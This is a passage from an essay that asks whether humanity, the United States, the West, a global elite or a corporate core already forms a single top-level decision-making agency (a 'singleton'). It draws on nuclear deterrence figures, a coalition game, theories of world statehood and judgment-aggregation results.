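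A military alliance usually remains a coalition. A coalition becomes a rival agency when it can hold its members to a decision they reject, while nobody outside can do the same to the coalition. NATO decides by consensus, and its treaty leaves each member to judge what action to take when another is attacked. Sweden could not join until 2024 because Türkiye and Hungary delayed their approval. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe, was closer to being one agency than NATO is, though the Soviet Union made most of its decisions. When the Czechoslovak government introduced reforms in 1968 that the Soviet leaders disliked, the Soviet Union and several allies invaded and ended them.

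A nuclear-armed state is the clearest example of a rival agency. It has a government and its own forces, and usually no higher authority can reverse its decisions on matters it considers vital. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders to states, but each of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto them. North Korea has no veto. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and the Council has repeatedly ordered it to give up its programme, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

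These answers come in degrees and vary with the subject, which could become a problem for the view. Bull considered a future he called "new mediaevalism", in which states would share authority with unions such as Europe's, breakaway regions, private armies and international firms, until nobody was supreme anywhere. Medieval Europe had worked somewhat like this, with popes, emperors, kings and towns all claiming the obedience of the same people. It would be hard to say how many agencies stood at the top of such a world, but there would still be no singleton, because no single agency could settle their disputes. Bull concluded in 1977 that the states system was not yet giving way to anything of the kind.

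### Secession and civil war

Secession shows what separates a faction from a rival, because a group that secedes is trying to turn from one into the other. On 27 October 2017 the Catalan parliament declared independence. Spain's prime minister dismissed the Catalan government the same day, and civil servants and police accepted direct rule from Madrid. Catalonia had a decision procedure but few means to use against the Spanish state, which overruled it without a battle.

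The American Confederacy lasted much longer. By the summer of 1861 it had a congress, a currency and an army that could win battles, and the federal government needed four years of war to defeat it. No test could have settled its status in 1862, because the two sides were still fighting over whether the federal government could overrule it. It seems best to count both governments as rival agencies while the outcome was open, since each was making decisions that the other could not reverse. A state can therefore stop being the only highest agency in its territory without losing the war, or even its legal claim to the territory.

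Even if the Second World War was humanity's civil war, humanity was not a singleton while it lasted, because a civil war is a period in which a territory has more than one agency at the top. Someone who thinks humanity is already a singleton might argue that if North and South were parts of one country in 1862, perhaps Germany and the Soviet Union were parts of one humanity in 1942. The comparison is worth taking seriously, since people have often called wars between Christians or between Europeans civil wars. But North and South had shared a government before 1861, and the federal government fought to restore its authority over both, whereas humanity had no government in 1939 to split or restore.

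That leaves peacetime between the great powers, when many of their disputes go to diplomats or courts. Peace does not show whether states are factions or rivals, because both can settle disputes without fighting. The answer depends on what would happen if one state refused to give way, and nuclear weapons affect that outcome more than anything else.

### Nuclear weapons and the power to refuse

Kristensen and Korda publish their estimates in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Their figures for January 2026 are:

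| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| **All nine** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

Counts of nuclear warheads are estimates, and they have become harder to make because the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces expired in February 2026, and several governments now publish less than they did. Russia and the United States have about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986.

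A state's ability to refuse to obey depends on how much of its arsenal would survive an attack, so a warhead count alone is a poor measure of it. A thousand missiles would protect nobody if an enemy could destroy all of them on the ground in one morning. Strategists call a force that could survive an attack and still retaliate a second-strike force.

Missile submarines are the usual way to secure the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, because they are very hard to find. Britain has four and normally keeps one at sea, with about 40 warheads of up to 100 kilotons each. If an enemy destroyed every British base and city but missed that submarine, its crew could still fire warheads totalling up to 4,000 kilotons, roughly 270 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States has 14 such submarines, Russia 13, China 6 and France 4. China keeps most of its warheads in storage,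 separate from their missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have up to 34 deployed with its forces. They read this as an effort to strengthen its ability to strike back.

A state with a second-strike force is very hard to overrule on anything it considers vital, because its opponents cannot disarm it without risking their own cities, even if they outnumber it, outvote it and have the law on their side. France can refuse an order from Russia and China together, even though they have about 17 times as many usable warheads. A second-strike force is therefore the clearest mark of a rival agency. Wealth, population and ordinary armies also make a state hard to overrule, but a strong enough coalition can usually overcome them with losses it might accept.

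However, this power is much more useful for refusing demands than for commanding others. Other states can still impose sanctions on a nuclear-armed state or outbid it for allies. A threat to retaliate is also hardest to believe when the stakes are small, since carrying it out might destroy the country that made it. The European Union overrules France on fishing quotas, for example, and nobody expects France to respond by threatening nuclear war.

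Who controls the weapons also matters. The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, and Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft are assigned to deliver some of them in a war. The bombs remain in American custody, so Belgium cannot use them to defy the United States or anyone else. Ukraine was in a similar position in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left well over a thousand long-range warheads on Ukrainian territory. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine gave up the warheads within five years.

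Britain is a less clear-cut case. Its government can order a launch on its own authority, but it has bought the right to 58 missiles from a pool it shares with the United States Navy. If Washington ended the arrangement, the missiles already at sea would still work, but Britain would presumably struggle to maintain its force over the following years. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated" and set up a joint steering group, but the forces remain independent, so the two countries are still separate agencies, though more closely allied than before.

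Stability between rival powers depends on technology. Bostrom notes that many strategists date Cold War stability to the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The United States briefly tried keeping bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos protected their owner, but in large numbers they could also threaten the other side's missiles and so make a crisis worse. Submarines largely avoided this problem. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first might have survived almost unharmed, or at least expected to, so each side would have had good reason to attack before the other did.

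His example concerns the danger of war, but it also bears on how many agencies can exist at the highest level. If one government could safely destroy everyone else's weapons, the others could no longer refuse its orders. The present number of rival agencies therefore depends partly on accidents of physics and engineering, such as the difficulty of finding a submarine in an ocean. If that were easy, the world might already have a singleton, or might have destroyed itself in the attempt to make one.

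A second-strike force protects a state only from outsiders. In 1991 the Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and no foreign power overruled it, but it still broke up into fifteen states within a few months because its own republics stopped obeying the central government.

### A game with three blocs

Since no one can force the nuclear powers into a single order, such an order might hold together only if none of them would gain by leaving. A simple game makes this condition exact. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, have 100 units of wealth to divide. A bloc that breaks away alone gets nothing, but any two can break away together and take some amount for themselves. A division is stable if no bloc or pair of blocs could get more by breaking away, and game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core.

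In one version of the game, any two of three blocs can seize all 100 units. The blocs begin with a fair division of 34 for A and 33 each for B and C. B and C have only 66 between them, so they join forces and take 50 each. A now has nothing, so it offers C 60 units to change sides, keeping 40. C accepts, and B is left with nothing. B then offers A an equal split, which A prefers to its 40, so C drops out, and the cycle can continue forever.

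No cleverer division would stop it. To be stable, a division must already give every pair at least 100:

- A + B ≥ 100
- B + C ≥ 100
- A + C ≥ 100

Each bloc appears twice in this list, so adding the three lines gives 2(A + B + C) ≥ 300. The blocs would need at least 150 units between them, but they have only 100, so no division is stable and the core is empty.

Now suppose that any two blocs can secure only 60 units on their own. The same addition gives 2(A + B + C) ≥ 180, so a stable division needs at least 90 units, and the three blocs have 100. A division of 34, 33 and 33 is stable because every pair holds at least 66, which is more than it could get by leaving. So is any other division of the 100 units that gives no bloc more than 40, because the other two then have at least 60 between them. A division of 45, 30 and 25 is unstable because the two poorer blocs have 55 together and could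 get 60 by leaving. If any two blocs could secure more than 66⅔ units, no division would be stable.

Nuclear deterrence can turn one version of the game into the other. Suppose that A and B attack C for its share, and that C's surviving missiles destroy 40 units of wealth before C is defeated. The winners then have 60 to share instead of 100. If everyone expects this, a division of 34, 33 and 33 holds, although it would have collapsed without the missiles. In this model, a whole stays together when every part would lose by breaking away, even if the blocs neither like nor trust one another.

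But even with a non-empty core, there can still be three agencies at the top. In the stable version, nobody decides anything on behalf of all three blocs. Each works out what it could gain by leaving and stays, as three wary rivals would in a long peace. If a new problem came up, such as a dispute over the seabed, they would have no procedure for settling it.

An empty core is compatible with there being only one agency. Suppose that three parties of equal size sit in a national parliament and have to divide a budget of 100 by majority vote. Any two of them can take it all, so no division is stable, and coalitions may well form and collapse every year. The country stays united because a party that loses the vote cannot take a third of the army and leave, so it accepts the result and tries to win the next vote. If a losing party could and would leave with its share of the army, the parties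 would have become rival agencies, and the parliament would be a place for them to negotiate.

The model also omits important features of relations between states. It assumes that two blocs can make a binding agreement to share what they seize, though under anarchy nobody would enforce it. B has a good reason to refuse to help A defeat C, because it might then face a much stronger A, but the model does not account for this. It treats the amount two blocs can secure as fixed, whatever the third does in response. It also leaves out the many countries that belong to no bloc and the damage that a nuclear war would do to them.

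Above all, it treats each bloc as a single player. A bloc contains regions, parties and generals that may decide they would do better by leaving, as the Soviet republics did in 1991. A model of that year with the United States, the Soviet Union and China as its three players could have shown a stable division of the world even though the Soviet Union was about to break up.

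## The case that a part of humanity already rules

The breakup of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only superpower, and some scholars concluded that it now stood above all other states. Others have placed the highest power in the West as a whole, in a network with no capital city, or in an elite whose members agree on policy but hold no common office. On each of these views, a part of humanity is something like the ruler of the world.

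Under Bostrom's definition, a part of humanity could be a singleton, since even a world dictator would count. But that part would have to make decisions as one body and be able to stop a determined challenger. Most of the writers who come closest to arguing that such a group already rules don't claim that it meets both conditions.

### One state above the others

Scholars of international relations classify systems of states by their number of "poles", or states in the top class of power. The Cold War had two. After 1991 many thought the United States was the only one left, but expected this "unipolar" system to be short-lived and violent. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the American political scientist William Wohlforth argued that it was both durable and peaceful. He thought the American lead was too large for any rival to close soon. Geography, in his view, also made an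 opposing coalition less likely. Earlier coalitions had formed against strong states in Europe and Asia, such as France, Germany and the Soviet Union, but oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. He also considered a coalition a poor substitute for a strong state, because its members find it hard to act together. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

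In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro disputed the claim about peace. He avoided the word "stability" because some scholars had used it to mean durability alone and others to mean both durability and peace. Durability does not require peace, since a ruler could last for centuries while fighting rebels every year.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued that the American lead had shrunk but not disappeared, and called the result "partial unipolarity". They were answering the many politicians and analysts who, by the 2020s, thought China had grown so much that the world was multipolar, with three or more poles. They compared 13 kinds of equipment that let a country operate anywhere in the air, on the open sea or in space, such as aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them,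 and more than a third in only two. American firms took 53 per cent of world profits in high-technology industries, compared with 6 per cent for Chinese firms.

Critics disputed both the measurement and its importance. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply on the website of CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, argued that the same indicators point to the end of unipolarity. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* agreed that multipolarity is a myth, but defined polarity as the number of great powers. Bilahari Kausikan (2023), in *Polarity Is What States Make of It*, accepted that the United States was dominant by most measures but thought this "beside the point", because the argument rests on an overly formal idea of multipolarity.

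Kausikan's objection matters most for the question of who rules, and Brooks and Wohlforth had partly conceded it. They define polarity by a state's resources, such as soldiers, money and technology, rather than by its influence, and they repeat this definition in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023). By this definition, the United States could be the only pole and still fail to get its way, as it did in Afghanistan. Unipolarity therefore does not mean that the United States rules anyone, and whoever calls the country the world's singleton must also show that it can turn its resources into obedience.

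The United States meets the first condition about as well as any state does. It has a president, a congress and courts, through which it settles disagreements and then acts. But these institutions decide only for the United States, which has to persuade, pay or threaten everyone else to comply.

The United States does not meet the second condition. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite American warnings, and the United States armed Ukraine without fighting Russia directly. Brooks and Wohlforth see the invasion as a sign of Russian weakness, since Russia was fighting for influence over a country it had once expected to keep as an ally. They may be right, but it is hard to call the United States a world ruler if even a weak challenger went ahead anyway. They add that Russia would be very unlikely to attack an actual American ally. Being able to protect its allies in this way is a great deal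 of power, but far less than the United States would need to overrule its enemies.

More recent evidence also shows a large gap between having resources and being able to command others. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the United States had spent $997 billion on its military in 2024, still more than three times China's $314 billion. In 2023, Brooks and Wohlforth had thought that the United States could punish other countries economically "without worrying much about what they might do in response". They reasonably thought that if China sold its American government bonds, the American central bank could simply buy them.

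In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers of cars and weapons need. The two governments cut their tariffs in May and agreed a one-year truce in October. Although China also had good reasons to settle, and one dispute doesn't disprove a theory, the United States would not have had to bargain for these exports if it could overrule China.

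The American government has also begun to distance itself from the role. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 rejected global domination as an aim. A state can rule without admitting it, but if Wohlforth was right about the main threat to unipolarity, that threat would begin roughly this way.

### The West as one state

The British sociologist Martin Shaw proposed a larger ruling group. In *Theory of the Global State* (2000), he argued that the states of North America and western Europe, together with Japan and a few others, had combined their armed power so thoroughly since 1945 that they had become a single Western state in all but law. He counted states as separate only where organised violence between them was a real possibility. French and German armies had fought three wars in seventy years, but once neither country planned for another, Shaw thought their border no longer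 divided two centres of force. Alliances such as NATO organised the Western bloc militarily, and the United Nations gave it a claim to act for the whole world.

Shaw called this state "global" because of its reach and its claims to authority, but he did not think it governed everyone. Russia, China and India remained outside it as states of an older, partly imperial kind, and he described the change as an unfinished revolution.

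His view depends on a loose definition of a state. The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and nobody has such a monopoly over the world. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) writes that if this requirement is relaxed, a world state might already exist or might soon, and he cites Shaw for the second possibility. Wendt thinks relaxing the requirement makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting. The looser definition is not enough for a singleton, because any force the West does not control could be used against it.

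Shaw's bloc has sometimes decided as one. In 1999 NATO's nineteen members bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, until its army left Kosovo. But four years later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq while France and Germany opposed the war. Shaw could fairly answer that parts of a state may quarrel too, and that nobody expected French and American soldiers to shoot at each other. Still, France could not stop the invasion, the United States could not make France join it, and no Western body had the authority over both to settle the dispute.

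Even the criterion of violence is now less clearly met. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Few people expected a war, but Shaw's argument depends on such a war being out of the question, and Denmark could no longer assume that it was.

Among challengers, the bloc could overrule Yugoslavia, which had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, but it has not been able to overrule Russia.

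### An empire without a capital

The American theorist Michael Hardt and the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri argued in *Empire* (2000) that sovereignty has moved from nation states into a network of governments, international organisations and corporations that all follow the same logic, roughly that of the world market. They called this network Empire and denied that any state or group of states rules the world. Unlike older empires, which expanded outwards from a capital, Empire has no capital or frontier, because on their account the market has already drawn in every territory.

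Hardt and Negri describe the network as a pyramid. The United States is at the top because of its military strength, and just below it are a handful of rich states and the institutions through which they manage the world's money. Multinational companies come next, along with most of the other states. At the bottom are bodies that claim to speak for ordinary people, such as charities, the media and the United Nations General Assembly. Hardt and Negri think that the "multitude", the people whose work keeps the network going, may one day replace it.

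This picture helps to explain why governments that disagree about nearly everything else have often adopted similar rules for trade and finance. It is much harder to say what Empire has ever decided. If a central bank's committee raises interest rates and a factory on another continent closes as a result, perhaps nobody decided that the factory should close. In this respect Empire resembles the market, to which Waltz compared the states system. Hardt and Negri would probably accept this, since they set out to describe power that has no ruler. Empire can therefore be a singleton only if following the same logic is enough to make many bodies one agency, as Bostrom also assumes in his example of converging values.

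They also expected Empire to have no outside challengers. They thought that wars between imperial powers were over and that later wars would be more like police operations within a single order. Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine looks more like the old kind of war. The supposed network was also divided in its response. Western governments imposed sanctions, while China and India bought more Russian oil.

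### A world elite that agrees

Robin Hanson, the economist who hosted the 1998 debate in which Bostrom explained his concept, proposes a world elite as a different candidate in *The World Forager Elite* (2020). He is puzzled that most countries copied American rules on nuclear power and private aircraft, because if those rules held the technologies back, some other country should have gained an advantage by rejecting them. He writes that countries also adopted similar policies on allocating radio frequencies, restricting prediction markets, and human cloning, though many people had expected China to go its own way on cloning.

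Hanson's explanation is that well-connected people around the world talk until they reach a consensus, which officials everywhere then feel pressure to follow. A regulator who fails will get far more blame for having done something unusual than for having done what every other regulator does. Hanson compares this to how bands of foragers settled disputes. Everyone gossiped about the problem until an opinion formed, and then went along with it because anyone who refused would lose status. Nobody gave orders, though some people's opinions counted for far more than others'.

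Hanson considers other explanations for the shared policies. They might be the best ones, but he thinks many look wrong on close inspection. Great powers may have put pressure on other countries over nuclear power because it is so close to nuclear weapons. He later added a suggestion from the economist John Nye that a few rich countries regulate a new technology first, and cautious officials elsewhere copy them. Nye's suggestion could explain several of Hanson's examples without a world elite.

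Copying an old standard can't explain Hanson's best example. In early 2020, he argues, health authorities were planning to treat the new coronavirus much like earlier outbreaks, until elites changed their minds and most of the world turned to lockdowns and masks almost at once. Shared news might explain such a sudden change. Governments everywhere were watching hospitals in northern Italy fill up, so Hanson's claim that no strong new evidence had appeared seems too quick.

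The consensus was also weaker than Hanson suggests. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown. He lists cheap rapid tests and "challenge trials", which deliberately infect volunteers, among the ideas that authorities everywhere had rejected. Within six months of his post, Britain was using rapid tests on a large scale and had begun a small challenge trial, though too late to speed up the first vaccines.

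Still, Hanson's elite comes closer to deciding as one body than Hardt and Negri's network does. A forager band of thirty people that talks until it agrees has made a decision, and Hanson describes a process that could also change the decision later. It is less clear whether a few million people on several continents can do the same. Hanson points out that the system has no central command, and in *Staying Like Foragers* he worries that such talkative groups are contributing to the decline of civilisation.

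The elite enforces its views mainly through disapproval, which works best on people who want its good opinion. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, scientists all over the world condemned him. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but it could do that because it belonged to a state. The elite has much less power over a state that defies the consensus. In January 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, which is about as close as anything to an official representative of elite opinion on health, and it left a year later.

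### Who controls the corporations

Some people suspect that large firms and their owners are the real rulers. Better data is available on this view than on the others, because ownership leaves records. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston of ETH Zurich, is the most thorough attempt to trace ownership across the world.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" starts from a 2007 database covering more than 30 million firms and people. From these it selects 43,060 transnational corporations, companies that hold at least 10 per cent of the shares in firms in more than one country. It then traces shareholdings in both directions, down to every firm these corporations owned a part of and up to everyone who owned a part of them. The resulting network has 600,508 firms and shareholders, joined by just over a million ownership ties.

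Owning shares and controlling a company are different things, so the researchers needed a rule for getting from one to the other. They tried three:

- **Threshold model.** A shareholder with more than half the shares has full control, and the others have none.
- **Linear model.** Control is equal to the percentage of shares.
- **Relative model.** A shareholder's control depends on how large the other holdings are. Each holding is squared and divided by the sum of all the squares, so a 20 per cent holder facing eight holders of 10 per cent each gets 0.04 ÷ 0.12, or a third of the control.

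Value here means a firm's operating revenue, the money it takes in from its business. A shareholder's total control is the revenue it controls in the firms it owns shares in directly, plus the revenue it controls through those firms. Suppose Anna owns 60 per cent of firm B, which owns 60 per cent of firm C, and each firm has a revenue of 100. In the threshold model, Anna controls all 200. In the linear model, she controls 96, made up of 60 from B and 36 from C (60 per cent of 60 per cent).

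The simple sum goes wrong when firms own each other. If B also owns part of a firm that owns part of B, the calculation goes in a circle and counts the same revenue repeatedly. In a test network of six firms worth 1 unit each, it put one firm's control at 54 units. Vitali and colleagues therefore removed every link leading back to a firm before adding up what it controlled, which reduced the 54 to 3.7. They also adjusted the calculation so that an outside shareholder with a small stake in one member of such a circle wasn't credited with control of the whole circle. Without these corrections, the study would have greatly overstated the power of the firms it focuses on.

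Three-quarters of the network formed a single connected piece, which accounted for 94 per cent of the corporations' revenue. At its centre was a core of 1,318 firms (the text once gives 1,347) in which every firm owned a share of every other, directly or through a chain. Together they held about three-quarters of one another's shares.

Control was more concentrated than revenue. Just 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over the revenue of all the corporations, and 147 of these were corporations in the core. Those 147 alone held nearly 40 per cent, and about three-quarters of them were banks, insurers and other financial firms. The choice of rule made little difference:

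| Model of control | Holders with 80% of control | Of these, corporations in the core | Share of control held by those in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 763 | 151 | 39.5% |
| Threshold | 737 | 147 | 38.4% |
| Relative | 648 | 122 | 37.3% |

The British bank Barclays came first, with about 4 per cent of all control. Control here means how much revenue a shareholder could influence, whether or not it does so. The researchers call the top holders in the core an economic "super-entity", but they write that no study has shown or ruled out that the group "has ever acted as a bloc".

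Concentrated ownership does not show that the owners decide together, and some of the evidence in the paper suggests that they decide separately. Vitali and colleagues cite research on voting at shareholder meetings, in which a Fidelity fund voted against company managers only 33 per cent of the time, while funds in eleven other cases did so more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Other entries on their list may not reflect control. Number 39, for example, is the Depository Trust Company, a clearing house that holds shares on behalf of other people. But they also cite national studies in which even small cross-holdings weakened competition between airlines, carmakers and banks. Owners might well keep prices high together without being able to agree on anything larger.

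The financial crisis tested the core's power the year after the data were collected. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers, number 34 on the list, was about to fail. Barclays tried to buy it, but the British authorities would not approve the deal in time, and Lehman went bankrupt. Governments then rescued several others on the list, including UBS, ING and Lloyds, and the British state became Lloyds's largest shareholder. If the core ruled the states, it is odd that it needed their permission to save one member and their money to save others. One could answer that states paid because the banks had become too important to lose. That is real power over governments, but it comes from the damage a collapse would do, and the banks would have had it even without agreeing on a plan.

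More recent disputes fit the same pattern, although ownership has changed a good deal since 2007. BlackRock, now the world's largest asset manager, was not among the top 50 then. In November 2024 Texas and ten other American states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings together to cut coal production. BlackRock denied it. In January 2025 it left an alliance of asset managers that had pledged to work towards net zero emissions, and within days the alliance suspended its main activities. If the accusation was true, the firms had acted jointly on one industry. Even then, political pressure and the threat of a court case were enough to break up the more public form of their cooperation.

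### A world state still to come

Wendt thinks that none of these candidates rules the world yet, but that a world state is inevitable, and he guesses that it will take one or two centuries. It would have a worldwide monopoly on legitimate organised force and could act as a single agent. Before it could form, people and states would have to stop routinely seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force.

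The result could look different from today's states. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as a common structure could command those armies against a threat. It would not need a single leader. Wendt suggests that a "completed" European Union extended to the whole world would qualify. It would also be a singleton, because its members could no longer refuse a decision about war.

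Wendt argues in part that states in an arms race keep inventing more destructive weapons, because a technical lead can win a war. As war gets worse, it makes more sense to organise security on a larger scale. But Wendt does not think fear alone is enough to make states create a common power. Nuclear deterrence may make a stand-off bearable enough that states prefer it to giving up their independence. Creating a common power is also a coordination problem in Bostrom's sense.

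Wendt therefore adds a second force, taken from the German philosopher Hegel. People want others to recognise them as someone who counts and who may not simply be killed or used. Groups want this too, because a person whose group does not count can be killed for belonging to it. When two sides recognise each other, each accepts limits on how it may treat the other, and over time they begin to think of themselves as members of a larger group. Wendt argues that European states did this in 1648, when they accepted each other's sovereignty and became a society with rules to defend.

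From this he derives five stages. In the first, states do not recognise each other and fight without limits. If one is much stronger, it conquers the other. If they are equally strong, they wear each other out until recognition seems better than war. That leads to a society of states, which still permits limited wars. A world society then extends recognition to individuals as well as states, and a system of collective security protects everyone against aggressors. Finally, a world state makes that protection binding.

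The theory gives a reason to doubt that any part of humanity could rule the rest for long. If one state conquered the world and treated the conquered as inferiors, they would keep trying to break away, and holding them down would take a lot of resources. Wendt adds Hegel's argument that the conqueror would not even get the recognition it wanted, because it would put little value on recognition from people it regarded as worthless. He concedes that very unequal orders have lasted for centuries, and that their subjects have sometimes accepted them. A world empire would still be a singleton while it lasted, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require permanence. Wendt's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that such an empire would last, but it leaves open whether one exists today. His answer to that question is that nobody can yet hold a great power to account for using force.

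Critics have mainly attacked the word "inevitable". Vaughn Shannon objected that it leaves too little room for human choice, and Shannon and Wendt (2005) argue the point from both sides in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*. *Emergence of World Statehood*, a chapter of *World Statehood*, calls the story about recognition instructive but says it is unclear what kind of claim the story is meant to be. Wendt's theory also allows for setbacks of any length if progress later resumes, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. In a talk at Hiram College twelve years after the article, Wendt (2015) still defended its conclusion, although he had put off turning the article into a book.

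According to Wendt, a world state becomes more attractive to states as war becomes more terrible. But the weapons that are supposed to push states together could also destroy them before they unite, and that setback could not be reversed.

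## What makes a group a decision-making agency

Wendt's world state would clearly be an agency, because it would have an accepted procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure, and neither do Hanson's elite or Hardt and Negri's network. Whether any of these three could be a singleton depends on what a group must have to count as making decisions.

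Under the strictest standard, a group counts as an agency if it forms judgements and aims through a procedure that keeps them coherent, and then acts on them. A less demanding standard requires only that treating the group as an agent be the best way to predict what it will do, whatever procedure it uses. Bostrom's standard seems looser than either, since he counts people who share values, or who follow one enforced code, as an agency.

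### Judgements, aims and a procedure

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be agents in their own right, over and above the people in them. They use one definition of an agent for people, groups and machines. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets it out, the definition has three conditions, each necessary and all together sufficient:

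- **Representations.** The agent has beliefs, or something like them, about how things are.
- **Motivations.** It has desires or preferences about how things should be.
- **Processing and action.** It can work with these states and act on them.

An agent in this sense can be very simple. One of List and Pettit's examples is a small robot on a table top that registers which cylinders have fallen, aims to have them standing, and moves to set them upright. It doesn't need feelings or an understanding of why anyone would want the cylinders upright.

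Groups have a harder time meeting the conditions because their members start out with separate beliefs and aims. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine their members' judgements, gives the example of a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre. The pedestrians may all expect rain, want to stay dry and run for the same doorway, but the crowd has not decided to do so. It has no way to make a joint declaration. An expert panel or a court can make one through a procedure such as a vote or an agreed form of discussion.

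### Three blocs and a comet

When a group combines its members' opinions by voting, it can end up with a set of judgements that no reasonable person would hold. Suppose three blocs of equal weight have to decide what to do about a comet that may be heading for the Earth. They all accept that joint action is required if and only if the hazard is serious and joint action would prevent it.

| | The hazard is serious | Joint action would prevent it | Joint action is required |
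|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

No bloc has made a mistake in its reasoning. B thinks the comet is dangerous but that nothing would stop it. C thinks the comet is too small to matter but that a rocket could deflect it. Yet majorities hold that the hazard is serious, that joint action would prevent it, and that joint action is not required. Together, these views contradict the one principle that all three blocs accept.

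Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a court that cannot find a defendant not liable while also stating that both conditions for her liability hold. The court can take majority votes on the conditions and deduce the verdict, or vote on the verdict and ignore the judges' views on the conditions.

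The blocs have the same choice. If they vote on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, they launch a rocket. If they vote only on the conclusion, they do nothing, although no bloc has changed its mind. The first method commits B and C to paying for a mission that each thinks pointless. The second leaves the group without a view on whether the comet is dangerous, which it will soon need. If the next question is whether to evacuate the coasts, the group may well vote yes because a majority thinks the comet is dangerous, even though the group has just voted not to deflect it.

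A cleverer voting rule would not help. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands:

- It works for any consistent opinions the members may hold.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the result on each depends only on what the members think about that one.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

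For the three blocs, the proof is short. If the rule treats all blocs and all propositions alike, only the number of blocs that accept a proposition can matter. Two blocs accept that the hazard is serious, two accept that joint action would prevent it, and two accept that joint action is *not* required. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the group accepts none of them. Since it must have a view on everything, it then has to hold that joint action is required even though the hazard is not serious and joint action would not prevent it.

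### What a group must add to voting

So a group has to give up at least one of the demands to be coherent. It could require unanimity and accept that it will often have no view. In the example, the three blocs don't unanimously accept or reject any statement, so they have no joint opinion and the comet stays on course. Or the group could let one bloc decide, which is coherent but treats the members unequally.

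The blocs could also take the questions in a fixed order and vote on each one only if their earlier answers had not already settled it.

| Order of questions | Serious? | Preventable? | Required? | Whose view this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, preventable, required | Yes (vote) | Yes (vote) | Yes (deduced) | A's |
| Serious, required, preventable | Yes (vote) | No (deduced) | No (vote) | B's |
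| Preventable, required, serious | No (deduced) | Yes (vote) | No (vote) | C's |

Each order gives a consistent result that matches one bloc's original view, so whoever sets the order chooses which bloc's view the group adopts. The blocs would have to agree on the order beforehand, or have someone with the authority to set it, and stick to it even when they disliked the outcome.

A group also needs some way to notice that its judgements conflict, which majority voting doesn't provide. List and Pettit discuss a procedure in which members take a provisional vote on each question, check whether the answers fit together, and revise one if they don't. A person does something similar when they realise that two of their beliefs can't both be true.

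Finally, the members have to carry out the decision, including those who voted against it. If the blocs conclude that they must act jointly but B and C withhold their rockets, the group has declared a decision it cannot carry out.

Humanity probably comes closest to having such a procedure in international climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science, and its member governments approve the summaries line by line, so they have something like a joint judgement on whether the hazard is serious. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits them to a joint aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. But each government draws its own conclusion from these shared premises, because the agreement lets it set its own target for cutting emissions. The governments have never agreed on a voting rule for their climate conferences, so they decide by consensus. A government can also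 leave the agreement, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026.

On most other subjects humanity has less than this. Humanity could meet List and Pettit's standard without a world government, since a lasting council of blocs with a good enough procedure would be sufficient. Most states meet the standard fairly comfortably, but humanity as it is now does not.

### Predicting humanity as if it had a mind

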